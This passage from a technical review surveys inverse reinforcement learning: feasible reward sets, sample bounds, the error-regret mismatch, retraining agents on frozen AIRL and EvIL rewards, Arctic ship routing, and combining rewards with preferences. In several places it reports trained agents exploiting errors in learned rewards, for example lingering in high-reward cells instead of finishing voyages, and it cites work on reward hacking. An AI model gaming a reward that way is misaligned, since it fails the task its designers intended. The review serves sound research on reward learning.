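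Average-case methods weight the compatible rewards and minimise the average loss, which amounts to training on the average reward of the set, its *centroid*. In the example, L and M have the same average reward, so the method favours neither. If M were one step further away, or harder to reach, the method would favour one of them, but that preference would come from the weights and the new map. The weights are hard to choose neutrally. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method spreads them evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli, who propose the centroid, show that this makes some expert policies more probable than others before any demonstration is seen. They construct weights without this bias, but these still give no preference between L and M.

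### Actions whose outcomes nobody recorded

So far the learner has had a complete map. If it has only a fixed set of recordings, it may not know where actions that weren't recorded lead.

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this case for environments with finitely many states and actions, attempts of fixed length and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Earlier definitions of the feasible set required the expert's policy to be optimal from every state, including those it never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the policy earn the highest expected return from the start, so the learner doesn't need to know what the expert would have done in unvisited states.

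Checking whether a reward is compatible with the recordings still requires knowing what the rejected actions do. A reward of 2 in state L is compatible if no action leads to L, but not if one does. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, no algorithm can learn the exact feasible set from even infinitely many recordings if they omit part of the environment.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the true set of compatible rewards with two sets that an algorithm can learn. The smaller set contains rewards that make the expert optimal under every map consistent with the recordings, and the larger contains rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one such map. The true set lies between them. A candidate reward is therefore certainly compatible if it is in the smaller set, certainly incompatible if it is outside the larger one, and undecided otherwise. They ran this check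 on some hand-written rewards for highway driving.

The smaller set is disappointing when all the recordings come from the expert. In every state the expert visits, each reward function in the set must assign the expert's action an immediate reward at least as high as any other action's. If another action had a higher immediate reward and, for all anyone knows, led to the same next state, it would be better than the expert's.

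Suppose the robot arm's reward includes a small penalty for using energy. Moving towards the button gives −0.01, standing still gives 0, and pressing the button gives 1. This reward is sensible, and the expert's behaviour is optimal under it. But if the arm moves in every recording, the recordings don't rule out that standing still also presses the button, so we can't be certain that the reward is compatible. The reward that always passes this test gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other, which amounts to behavioural cloning. Lazzati and colleagues call this result "a bitter lesson".

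Recordings of other behaviour can help complete the map. If they show that standing still leads somewhere different, some higher rewards for standing still become certain. These recordings need not come from an expert, but they provide no information about what the expert wants. In the G, L and M example, the map was complete from the beginning, and the ranking of L and M was still missing.

### Degrees of compatibility

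A yes-or-no test also rejects nearly correct rewards along with badly wrong ones. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) give the example of a person who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another differs only in assigning 0 to the muffin. The feasible set excludes both because neither makes the muffin optimal, even though the first is nearly right.

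They therefore measure how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under a candidate reward. The shortfall is 0.01 for the first candidate and 1 for the second. Swapping the rewards that the first candidate assigns to the cake and the soup leaves its shortfall at 0.01, because the expert's choice of a muffin gives no information about those two. The measure makes the test less brittle, but it still doesn't rank the rejected options, just as L and M remain unranked.

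The change matters most in large environments. Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm that estimates the feasible set reliably may have to observe the expert in every state, even when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their proof, the expert makes one decision between two actions. The first gives an unknown reward θ, which is the same in every state, and the second gives 0. If the expert takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in even one state, θ must be 0. One unseen state in a million can therefore determine whether the feasible set contains the full range of values or only 0. The state of the robot arm consists of 39 continuous numbers, so observing the expert in every state is impossible.

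Under the graded measure, that one exception hardly matters. If all million states are equally likely at the start, the expert falls short of optimal by one-millionth under θ = 1. Lazzati and colleagues use this measure to build an algorithm that needs an amount of data that depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, provided that it may explore the environment freely.

Without exploration, it is again unknown where the actions the expert never took would lead. An environment with three states proves this. The expert always takes an action that leads from the start to state 1. The other action leads either to state 1 or to state 2, and even infinitely many recordings cannot show which, because the expert never takes it. The candidate reward is 1 in the start state and in state 2, and 0 in state 1. Under this reward, the expert's shortfall is 0 if the other action leads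 to state 1, and 1 if it leads to state 2. The most one can report about the shortfall is therefore an interval from 0 to 1.

### How rare visits enter the bounds

The recordings reach some states only rarely, and most guarantees for finite datasets depend on the smallest nonzero visit frequency.

Suppose the expert passes through a certain state by chance in one attempt out of 1,000. To have a 95 per cent probability of recording that state at least once, we need log(0.05) / log(0.999), or about 3,000, attempts. This term appears in the bound that Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove on the number of expert recordings needed. It does not depend on the desired accuracy, because one observation of a state is enough when the expert always acts the same way there.

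Learning where actions lead takes repeated observations. In the later bound of Lazzati and colleagues (2025), the number of additional recordings grows with 1/(ε² × d), where ε is the permitted error in the shortfall and d is the smallest non-zero frequency of any state-action pair at any step. If the rarest pair has a frequency of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the bound rises tenfold. Under a candidate reward, it is harder to estimate what somebody else could have earned than what the expert earns. The expert's earnings under one candidate reward can be estimated by averaging over its attempts, and the number of recordings this takes does not depend on d.

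A favourable sample-size bound is no evidence of good coverage. Pairs that never occur do not count towards d, so deleting the rarest recordings can improve the bound. But it makes the interval worse, because the learner then has to allow for every possible outcome of the deleted actions.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, derive a related bound differently. They assign each state a number v that must be at least the reward plus the discounted v of the next state, which makes v an upper limit on what any policy can earn from that state. If the expert earns as much as the starting state's v, the expert is optimal. These conditions are linear inequalities in v and the reward, so standard software can search the set of rewards that approximately satisfy them.

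With N recordings, the main sampling error in their guarantee is proportional to

B × √(number of states × number of actions / N)

B limits how many times more often a rival policy may visit a pair than the expert does. Setting B to 1 divided by the expert's smallest non-zero visit frequency includes every rival that uses only pairs the expert visits. If that frequency falls from 0.1 to 0.001, B rises from 10 to 1,000, and keeping the bound constant requires 10,000 times as many recordings. These recording requirements are upper limits, and a particular task may need far fewer.

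This choice of B guarantees that the expert is nearly optimal only against policies that stay within the pairs the expert visited. Kim and colleagues say that the guarantee holds against all policies, which is true only if the expert visits every pair. Their definition gives a visit ratio of zero to any pair that the expert never visits, so a policy that goes straight to L counts as close to the expert. The inequalities place no condition on such pairs either, and the method sets their rewards to 0. For example, a reward of −1 for every step on the expert's path to G and 0 for everything else passes the test however many recordings there are, because the only policy confined to the recorded pairs is the expert's own. Yet an agent trained on this reward would go to L or M.

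The bound has a further term, (1 + B) × γᴴ, where H is the length of a recording. Kim and colleagues tested the method in random environments with ten states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and recordings of 20 steps. If the expert visits all ten states, the least visited has a frequency of at most 0.1, so B is at least 10 and this term is at least 3.9. No policy can beat another by more than 2 on their scale, so the bound gives no information in these environments. The method still generally beat a maximum-likelihood alternative over 200 runs at each sample size.

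A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the expert over a random policy, which requires some recordings of random behaviour. These recordings can show that the random policy did worse at the task only if we assume that the expert's path deserves the higher score, and they add no observations of the expert's preferences.

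### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Imperfect demonstrators can be useful because they visit states that a good expert avoids. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that someone can put an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible. Their method keeps only the rewards that satisfy all these limits.

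Suppose that, besides the expert who goes to G, one demonstrator always goes to L and gets a return at most 1.8 below the best. The best return from S is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so 9(1 − ℓ) ≤ 1.8 and ℓ is at least 0.8. Another demonstrator always goes to M and falls short by at most 5.4, so m is at least 0.4. Now ℓ lies between 0.8 and 1 and m between 0.4 and 1, which are much narrower ranges than "anything up to 1". An agent that goes to L after G closes can lose at most 1.8. But ℓ = 0.8 with m = 1 is still possible, so we don't know whether L or M is better.

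A new demonstrator does not always shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the declared shortfall is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs not yet covered, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends half its time on other pairs, the set is guaranteed to shrink when the shortfall is below 0.005, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The set may also shrink when the shortfall is larger.

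They also give two ways to recover rewards that make the unseen optimal policy optimal. One requires that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a small declared shortfall. The other doesn't need near-optimal behaviour, but it does need demonstrators whose declared limits are nearly exact and who together expose every seriously wrong reward. In the example, a demonstrator still has to visit G, because if the recordings showed only L and M, a reward of 1 in L, 0 in G and 0.4 in M would satisfy both limits.

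Methods that fit a likelihood can fail on the same data, because they tend to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which the error of a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method stays fixed, while the error bound for their own set becomes arbitrarily small. Their bound holds only if the declared limits are true. If m is actually 0, the demonstrator who goes to M falls short by 9, and a declared limit of 5.4 excludes the true reward from the set. More recordings would not reveal the mistake unless the limits came into conflict.

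### A small average error can hide a large loss

Engineers often judge a learned model by its average error on data like its training data. For a learned reward, this average can be badly misleading, because training an agent on the reward changes which states the agent visits, and therefore which errors matter.

Suppose the true reward at L is 0 per step, and a learned reward mistakenly assigns 2 there but is correct everywhere else. If 0.1 per cent of the data come from L, the average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. An agent trained on this reward goes to L every time and gets a true return of 0, although it could have got 9. Its *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and its own, is 9, the same as if it stayed at S forever.

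If only 0.01 per cent of the data come from L, the average error falls to 0.0002 while the regret stays at 9. So for any positive error threshold, there is a data distribution on which a reward meets the threshold and still produces this regret. Fluri and colleagues examine this problem, the error-regret mismatch, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If the data are recordings of an expert who never visits L, even zero error on the data places no limit on the error at L.

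A small enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data distribution is fixed and covers every state-action pair. The error at any one pair is at most the average error divided by the smallest frequency of any pair. If no single error exceeds e, the return of any policy changes by at most 10e when γ is 0.9, and the regret is at most 20e. With a smallest frequency of 0.001, guaranteeing a regret below 1 would require an average error below 0.00005. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of this kind for episodes of fixed length. Their measure of error adds the largest error outside the data to the average error inside it. It therefore accounts for errors at pairs without data, but it requires knowledge of those pairs.

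Some measures follow regret more closely. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances that convert each reward to a standard form before comparing them, so two rewards that order all policies the same way have a distance of zero. A small distance is necessary and sufficient for a similar ordering of policies, and the distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 0 means that two rewards order policies in almost the same way, a distance near 1 means that the orders are almost opposite, and almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5.

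Such a distance is useful in a benchmark where the true reward is known, but it cannot be used to certify a reward learned from a workshop's recordings, where the true reward is unknown. The distance also depends on the dynamics and discount factor, so two rewards can be close while G is open and far apart once it is blocked.

### Why matching the expert needs less coverage

*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict all this. It concludes that the data have to cover only the state-action pairs that the expert visits, not the whole environment.

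Their method first fits a *world model*, a program that predicts the next state, to recorded transitions. It then looks for a reward whose best policy, trained inside the model with a penalty for unfamiliar regions, makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. To make the search practical, Zeng and colleagues replace this likelihood with a simpler objective. They prove that the two differ by at most a constant times

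γ / (1 − γ) × the world model's average error on the pairs the expert visits

With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 99, so the model has to be very accurate on the expert's pairs. Its errors on other pairs are not counted. Given enough recorded transitions from the expert's pairs, the learned reward is nearly as good as the best possible one.

But "best" means best at explaining the expert's actions inside the same world model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the action leading to L leads back to S. No policy can reach L inside the model, so a reward of 2 in L does not lower the likelihood of the expert's actions, and the theorem still holds. A policy trained inside the model would go to G, but an agent retrained on the frozen reward in the real environment would find L and stay there. The theorem therefore supports using the method for imitation, but gives much weaker support to the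 claim that the method recovers the true reward.

The negative results of Lazzati and colleagues concern the harder question of whether a given reward makes the expert optimal in the real environment. Answering it requires knowing where every reachable departure from the expert's path leads. There is no contradiction, because a reward can explain the expert's behavior perfectly in a model whose unvisited parts are wrong.

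Reusing the reward in a changed environment is even harder. To match the expert in the original environment, an agent needs only a reward that ranks L and M below G, and a crude penalty for leaving the expert's path is enough. After G closes, the agent has to choose between L and M, and that penalty does not show which is better. Even complete knowledge of the dynamics and infinitely many recordings of an expert who always chooses G would establish only the upper limits ℓ ≤ 1 and m ≤ 1.

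Recordings from a changed environment provide the missing information, in line with the two-environment theorem that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Observing the expert under two different discount factors also works. In the example, blocking G and recording the expert again is enough. The expert picked L with probability 0.001 and M with probability 0.0001 when G was open, but must now choose between L and M, and the maximum-entropy model predicts L with probability 0.91. Five recordings would show L more often than M about 99 per cent of the time, whereas 50 recordings with G open would probably have shown neither.

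## Can an agent be trained on the learned reward alone?

AIRL produces both an agent and a reward, and one can be good when the other is bad. The original agent learns from the reward as it changes, whereas a new agent trained from scratch on the frozen reward learns only from the final version. *Retraining* means training such a new agent and scoring it on the true task. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) argues that a method whose rewards fail this test has learned a policy, with the reward serving only as a training aid. That is enough for someone who needs one policy in one environment, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward with a different robot or a better learning algorithm.

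### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues retrained agents in changed environments, which is harder than retraining in the original one. In one test, a point moves through a small maze towards a goal. The way round the wall is on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards, so an agent that repeats the expert's route gets stuck. In the other test, a simulated four-legged ant has to run forwards. AIRL learned a reward from a healthy ant's demonstrations, and then Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the two front legs. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the damaged one has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

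A new agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3, against 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy learned with GAIL on the healthy ant scored −58.8 on the damaged one, so the AIRL reward closed about half the gap between the transferred policy's score and the score from training on the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, the ant did not move forward. In the maze, too, as the theory of shaping predicts, only the state-only reward led new agents to the goal consistently, while the action-dependent rewards favoured the old, blocked route.

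The comparison with GAIL overstates AIRL's advantage, because the GAIL policy received no training in the new environment. A fairer comparison is with the whole-trajectory method, whose rewards were also used to train new agents. Those agents scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with an action-dependent one.

Other groups have reproduced both the success and the shortfall. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) reports scores on the damaged ant of 175.5 with the state-only reward and 432.7 with the true reward, a ratio of about 41 per cent, as in 2017. In its maze, the scores were −8.1 with the state-only reward, −19.3 with the action-dependent reward and −5.0 with the true reward. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports 111.7 on the ant and −8.9 in the maze for state-only AIRL.

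Qureshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the penalty for large torques in the ant's true reward. A state-only reward cannot include this penalty, and the ant they retrained on one moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Their method learns an action-dependent reward but also encourages the original agent to seek states from which it can influence what happens next. New agents trained on that reward scored 348.4. An action-dependent reward can therefore transfer well from one body to another, though only a state-only reward is safe under every change.

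The learning algorithm also seems to matter. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) learns only from fresh experience, whereas *soft actor-critic* (SAC) reuses stored experience. In one group of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rewards that AIRL learned with PPO gave the best results, whether the new agent used PPO or SAC. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), whose version of AIRL reuses stored experience, reports that new agents failed to relearn when the ant's gait had to change a lot. It also suggests that the leg lengths in the 2017 test may have made relearning easier.

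A good result could still depend on when the reward's training was stopped. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checks this by saving six versions of a PPO-trained reward over one million steps late in training. New agents trained with each of the six did well in both the maze and ant tests.

### Failure in the original environment

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, got much worse results on a test that should be easier, retraining agents in the same environment as the demonstrations. They used four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, an ant and a humanoid. A standard adversarial method learned the rewards from 100 expert trajectories per task. On the ant, the new agent's score was negative. On the other three, new agents stopped improving before they reached the expert's level, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that no amount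 of further training would have helped.

Their standard method was based on GAIL rather than AIRL, so the result is weaker evidence about AIRL. The method's discriminator learns to give the expert a higher average score than the agent. Once the two behave identically, every reward function gives them the same average, so the objective no longer favours an informative one. AIRL's f should instead approach the logarithm of the expert's policy, which can be used to train a new agent. AIRL would fail in the same way to the extent that training in practice stops before f gets there.

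### Alternating updates and fully solved rounds

Sapora and colleagues attribute the failure to the way modern methods save computation. Older methods, such as maximum-entropy IRL, fix a reward, find the best policy for it, compare that policy with the expert, and only then adjust the reward. If one of these policies matches the expert, training on its reward has already produced expert behaviour.

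GAIL and AIRL instead change the reward a little, improve the policy a little, and repeat. The final policy results from the whole sequence of rewards, so no single reward has to be sufficient to train it. Suppose an early reward favours moving towards the button, and a later one, fitted when the arm already reaches it reliably, favours only pressing it firmly. The original agent learned both skills in order. A new agent trained only on the later reward starts far from the button and receives the same reward wherever it moves.

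Solving every round fully would take a great deal of practice. The settings that Sapora and colleagues list amount to 2,441 reward updates with 20,480 steps of practice for each, or about 50 million steps in total. Their expert needed 50 million steps to learn from the true reward once. Practising that long after every update would take 122 billion steps, although a method that solved each round might need fewer updates.

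*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) gives conditions under which a method that takes only one gradient step on the reward in each round still reaches a global optimum. The method maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions under the best policy for the current reward. A blank reward scores badly on this objective even when the agent already matches the expert. The problem with EvIL's standard method may therefore come from its objective as much as from its small steps.

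### What a beginner needs from the reward

One plausible reason for the final reward to be bad in practice, and not merely to lack a guarantee, is that the discriminator sees mostly competent behaviour late in training. Fu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping old trajectories. Suppose a beginner spends 40 per cent of its time with the arm behind the button and the trained agent spends 0.1 per cent there. A batch of 10,000 agent steps then contains 4,000 examples from that region at the start and 10 at the end. With so few examples, errors there hardly affect the loss, so updates that improve the scores in front of the button can spoil the scores behind it, where a new agent is likely to spend its first attempts.

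This explanation is an inference, because Sapora and colleagues designed their repairs around it but did not measure how the reward's accuracy on a beginner's states changed during training. The closest experiment, by McKinney and colleagues, tested rewards learned from comparisons. Using a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, they varied the original agent's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. With more practice, the original agents performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

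The reward model learns only from the compared clips, so the extra practice must have done harm by changing those clips. After 8 million steps, most of the clips showed high-scoring behaviour, while the clips from the shorter runs covered the whole range. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the model overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to agents that were just starting to learn. They found no significant effect of this kind in small environments with a finite number of states. An AIRL discriminator may be more prone to this problem because it compares the expert mainly with the agent's recent behaviour.

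A learned reward can also mislead a new agent by being too high. In another experiment by McKinney and colleagues, an agent earns rewards for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely left it, so the reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes wrongly gave high scores there. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the rewards from five separately trained networks were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The networks make different mistakes where there are no data, so averaging reduces the wrongly high scores.

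### The repairs in EvIL

Sapora and colleagues call their improved reward learning IRL++. It has three main parts:

- The discriminator trains on trajectories from every earlier version of the agent instead of only the latest. This changes the loss from a comparison with current behaviour to a comparison with the whole history.
- Five discriminators train with five separate agents, so that they see different states, and the reward is their average.
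- From time to time the program resets an agent to random weights, often at first and more rarely later. The discriminators then see beginners again, and each reset agent has to learn from a reward that is already well advanced.

An ablation study, which adds or removes one part at a time, measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the states that the agents visited:

| Method | One agent | Five agents |
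|---|---|---|
| Standard method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard method with the full history | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard method with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With five agents, resets alone produce most of the improvement, and removing them loses most of it. This fits the explanation based on beginners' states. But reset agents also visit a wider range of states, which can raise a correlation even if the reward is no more accurate at any given state. A larger reward network made the results worse, so the standard network was not simply too small.

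Even a correct reward can be slow to learn from, so Sapora and colleagues add a shaping term. In theory, the best potential is the value function of the optimal policy, because an agent then only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward. But a value network trained with an expert is likely to be accurate only in the states the expert visits. When Sapora and colleagues used such a network for shaping, it helped on the ant but slowed learning on the other three bodies.

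They therefore search for a potential by trial and error, using an *evolution strategy*. The program makes 64 randomly altered copies of the current potential, trains an agent with each, and measures the area under each agent's learning curve, which is larger if the agent improves sooner. It then shifts the potential towards the copies that did best and repeats the process for 300 generations. Because the true reward is unavailable, the learning curves show the learned reward, so a potential found this way can speed up learning but cannot correct a wrong reward.

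EvIL is the combination of IRL++ and the evolved shaping term. The table shows the retraining results in the original environment.

| Task | Standard reward | EvIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Stalls below the expert | Matches or exceeds the expert |
| Walker | Stalls below the expert | Marked improvement |
| Ant | Negative score | Thousands of points higher |
| Humanoid | Stalls below the expert | Matches or exceeds the expert |

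IRL++ without shaping also did much better than the standard reward, but it took a lot of practice, especially on the walker and the ant. Evolving the shaping also takes a lot of practice, with 64 × 300, or 19,200, training runs per task. For the hopper and the walker, each run covered only the first 20 per cent of training, so the total for each task was equivalent to 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues recommend the method only where a simulator that takes little computation to run can save practice in the real world.

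They also tested transfer in two ways. In one, the environment replaced 5 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones. In the other, they randomly varied limb lengths and joint ranges and tested ten variants of each body. In both tests, EvIL did best, followed by IRL++ and then behavioural cloning.

### Learning a reward without the loop

If no agent is trained while the reward is being learned, the reward cannot overfit to an agent's late behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, start with a diffusion model trained on demonstrations. This network generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and it gives the direction in which to adjust an action to make it more like the expert's. In the maximum-entropy model, this direction also shows how the expected return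 changes with the action. Chen and colleagues use it to reconstruct that return up to an unknown amount b(s) for each state.

This unknown amount adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which has the form of a shaping term. The method therefore has the same ambiguity as AIRL and resolves it by convention, choosing the b that keeps the implied rewards small and gives zero value to states where the task has ended. It also needs recordings of a simple reference policy, such as random behaviour.

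Chen and colleagues trained new SAC agents on these rewards in three mazes and a simulated kitchen, and the agents scored best or nearly best in most settings. The paper plots learning curves for the other methods but a single final score for its own, so it is hard to tell how well a frozen AIRL reward would have done. On a shared set of state-action pairs from six tasks, the average correlation with the true reward was 0.77 for their method and 0.66 for AIRL. An average over fixed data could still hide places where the learned reward is wrongly high and that a new agent would find. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an earlier maze experiment in which agents trained from scratch on an extracted reward earned 74 per cent as much as agents trained on the true reward.

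### New agents on Arctic shipping routes

In the most informative recent retraining test, *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) collected records of 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells about 7 kilometres wide. At each step, a simulated ship stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one. They froze each learned reward, trained a new PPO agent on it without access to the recordings, and counted how often the agent reached the destination within 512 steps on voyages held back from training. The results are averages over the last fifth of training, with three runs per learned reward.

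| Frozen reward | Voyages that reached the destination |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 9% |
| Linear maximum-entropy reward | 18% |
| Simplified AIRL | 59% |
| GAIL discriminator | 62% |
| AIRL with a state-only g | 81% |

The AIRL version with the best result separates the reward from the shaping, while the simplified version uses an ordinary classifier's raw output as the reward. GAIL's result is surprising because its ideal discriminator could not train an agent. In practice, the discriminator evidently falls short of that ideal and keeps some useful information, though GAIL's results varied more between runs than those of either AIRL version.

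Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also found the opposite of the failure in EvIL. They trained a variant of AIRL that infers hidden preferences for each ship. Its original agent reached the destination on only 4 per cent of voyages, less often than an agent moving at random, but new agents trained on its frozen reward succeeded on 59 per cent. A poor original agent therefore doesn't prove that the reward is poor. With the original code for this variant, however, the success rate of new agents fell to 35 per cent and varied widely between runs.

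An agent's success on a learned reward can depend on how long it trains. Agents trained on the linear reward reached the destination on up to 38 per cent of voyages, but this later fell to 18 per cent because they learned to linger in high-reward cells instead of finishing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar decline with a reward corrected by human feedback. New agents trained on corrected rewards controlled traffic, blood glucose and a simulated pandemic almost optimally, but the glucose controller got worse when it trained for much longer than the agents used to repair the reward. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during reward learning, which keeps them from exploiting errors that appear only with longer training.

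An agent can reach the destination without sailing as the crews did. The new agents trained on the simplified AIRL reward took less direct routes than the real ships. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed routes from this reward without training an agent, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. The linear reward gave the most realistic computed routes, even though agents trained on it performed worst, but the computed routes that the researchers plotted stopped short of the destination.

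## What happens when the learned reward is combined with human preferences or a task reward?

A frozen imitation reward contains errors that a new agent can find. A person's comparisons or a *task reward*, such as 1 point for reaching a goal, might correct them. How much they can correct depends on the formula that combines them with the imitation reward. Enough comparisons can override a probability distribution over rewards, and a task reward eventually overrides a fixed shaping potential. In a weighted sum, the imitation reward keeps its weight however long training lasts. A bounded residual can correct a fixed prior only up to that bound.

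### Narrowing a belief with comparisons

In DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, a person first steers the robot through the task. This demonstration gives each list of feature weights w a probability proportional to exp(β × the reward that w gives to the demonstration), as described earlier. The person then makes comparisons, and each one multiplies the probability of w by the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's answer under w.

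Suppose two candidate rewards remain, one right and one wrong, and the demonstration was so clumsy that the wrong candidate gives it 3 more units of reward than the right one does. With β = 1, the wrong candidate is exp(3), or about 20, times as probable. If each of the person's answers favours the right candidate by a factor of 2.7, three answers make the odds about even and a fourth puts the right candidate ahead. After three equally clumsy demonstrations, the odds would start at about 8,100 to 1 against the right candidate, and overturning them would take ten answers.

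Comparisons can therefore correct any demonstration, but they cannot add a missing feature. If the features leave out the gripper's angle, no choice of weights can express a preference about it. The demonstration term also omits the sum Z that maximum-entropy IRL divides by, although Z depends on the weights w, so it favours putting weight on features that are large in every possible trajectory, even if the demonstrator had no choice about them.

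DemPref picks each pair of trajectories so that either answer from the person will rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. If nearly all plausible candidates predict the same choice, that answer would rule out few of them, so DemPref picks pairs for which the candidates predict different choices.

Palan and colleagues tested this on simulated highway driving, a lunar lander and a Fetch robot arm reaching for a goal. They measured how closely the belief pointed towards the true weights. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref did as well as a comparison-only method did with 30 comparisons for driving, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. Three demonstrations did better than one on the lander, but on driving they did better only during the first 10 comparisons. On the arm, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this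 to the difficulty of demonstrating with the arm. As in the example above, several poor demonstrations concentrate the belief further from the truth.

A variant called Iterated Correction makes it easier to move away from a poor demonstration. The person ranks the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and whichever ranks highest takes the demonstration's place in the next question. On the driving task with a low-quality demonstration, Iterated Correction achieved in 10 questions what the ordinary version had not achieved in 25. With a high-quality demonstration, the ordinary version needed about 20.

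In a user study, 15 people trained a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person used both Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Significantly more people judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more preferred using DemPref. The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. Its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the robot in one of the test layouts than it had in training.

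The participants did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because it took about 45 seconds to generate each question. Many also struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, which put the demonstration-only system at a disadvantage.

### Using the reward as a shaping potential

Where a task reward exists, an imitation reward can help the agent find it sooner. Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a reward R to human demonstrations as a weighted sum of features and used it as a potential. At each step the agent receives

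task reward + γR(s′) − R(s)

As with any potential-based shaping, the optimal policy is the same as under the task reward alone. A wrong imitation reward therefore slows learning but does not change which policy is best. But the optimal policy also doesn't reflect the demonstrator's other preferences. If the task reward is given only for pressing the button, an expert's gentle movements can guide the agent's early attempts, but the agent has no lasting reason to be gentle.

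Suay and colleagues also tried a second variant that learns the potential during training. They tested both variants in a maze and in the video game Super Mario, with 10 demonstrations for each.

| Method | Maze: total reward over 150 episodes | Mario: episodes needed to pass the human's score | Mario: final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −151,526 | 11,000 | 1,410 |
| Fixed potential | −93,592 | 10,000 | 1,432 |
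| Learned potential | −113,689 | 4,000 | 1,399 |

Both variants sped up learning without significantly changing the final score. In Mario, the agents also outscored their human demonstrator, who averaged 1,224. When Suay and colleagues shortened the Mario recordings from 953 steps to 500 or 100, the agent with the learned potential collected less reward during training but finished with a similar score.

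The fixed potential could also mislead agents at first. In the maze's first episode, agents with this potential averaged −7,973 points, compared with −3,730 for agents without demonstrations. An agent loses 1 point per step and 10 points each time it hits a wall. Since an episode lasts at most 6,000 steps, the agents with the potential must have hit walls about 200 times on average. They still passed the human's score after 90 episodes, compared with 110 for agents without demonstrations.

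The learned potential does not have the same guarantee. Its purpose is to give the agent the whole imitation reward at each step instead of the difference between two states. A second value function Φ trains on the negative of the imitation reward, so that after convergence

Φ(s, a) = −R(s) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R(s). The left-hand side is the shaping term, so the agent receives the task reward plus R(s).

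Suay and colleagues relied on an earlier proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in that proof. The shaping terms from any moment on add up to minus the current potential, which depends on the action, but the proof used the initial potential, which is zero. Suppose two actions have task values of 5 and 4, and the imitation reward adds 2 to the first and 4 to the second. The totals are 7 and 8, so the agent chooses the worse action.

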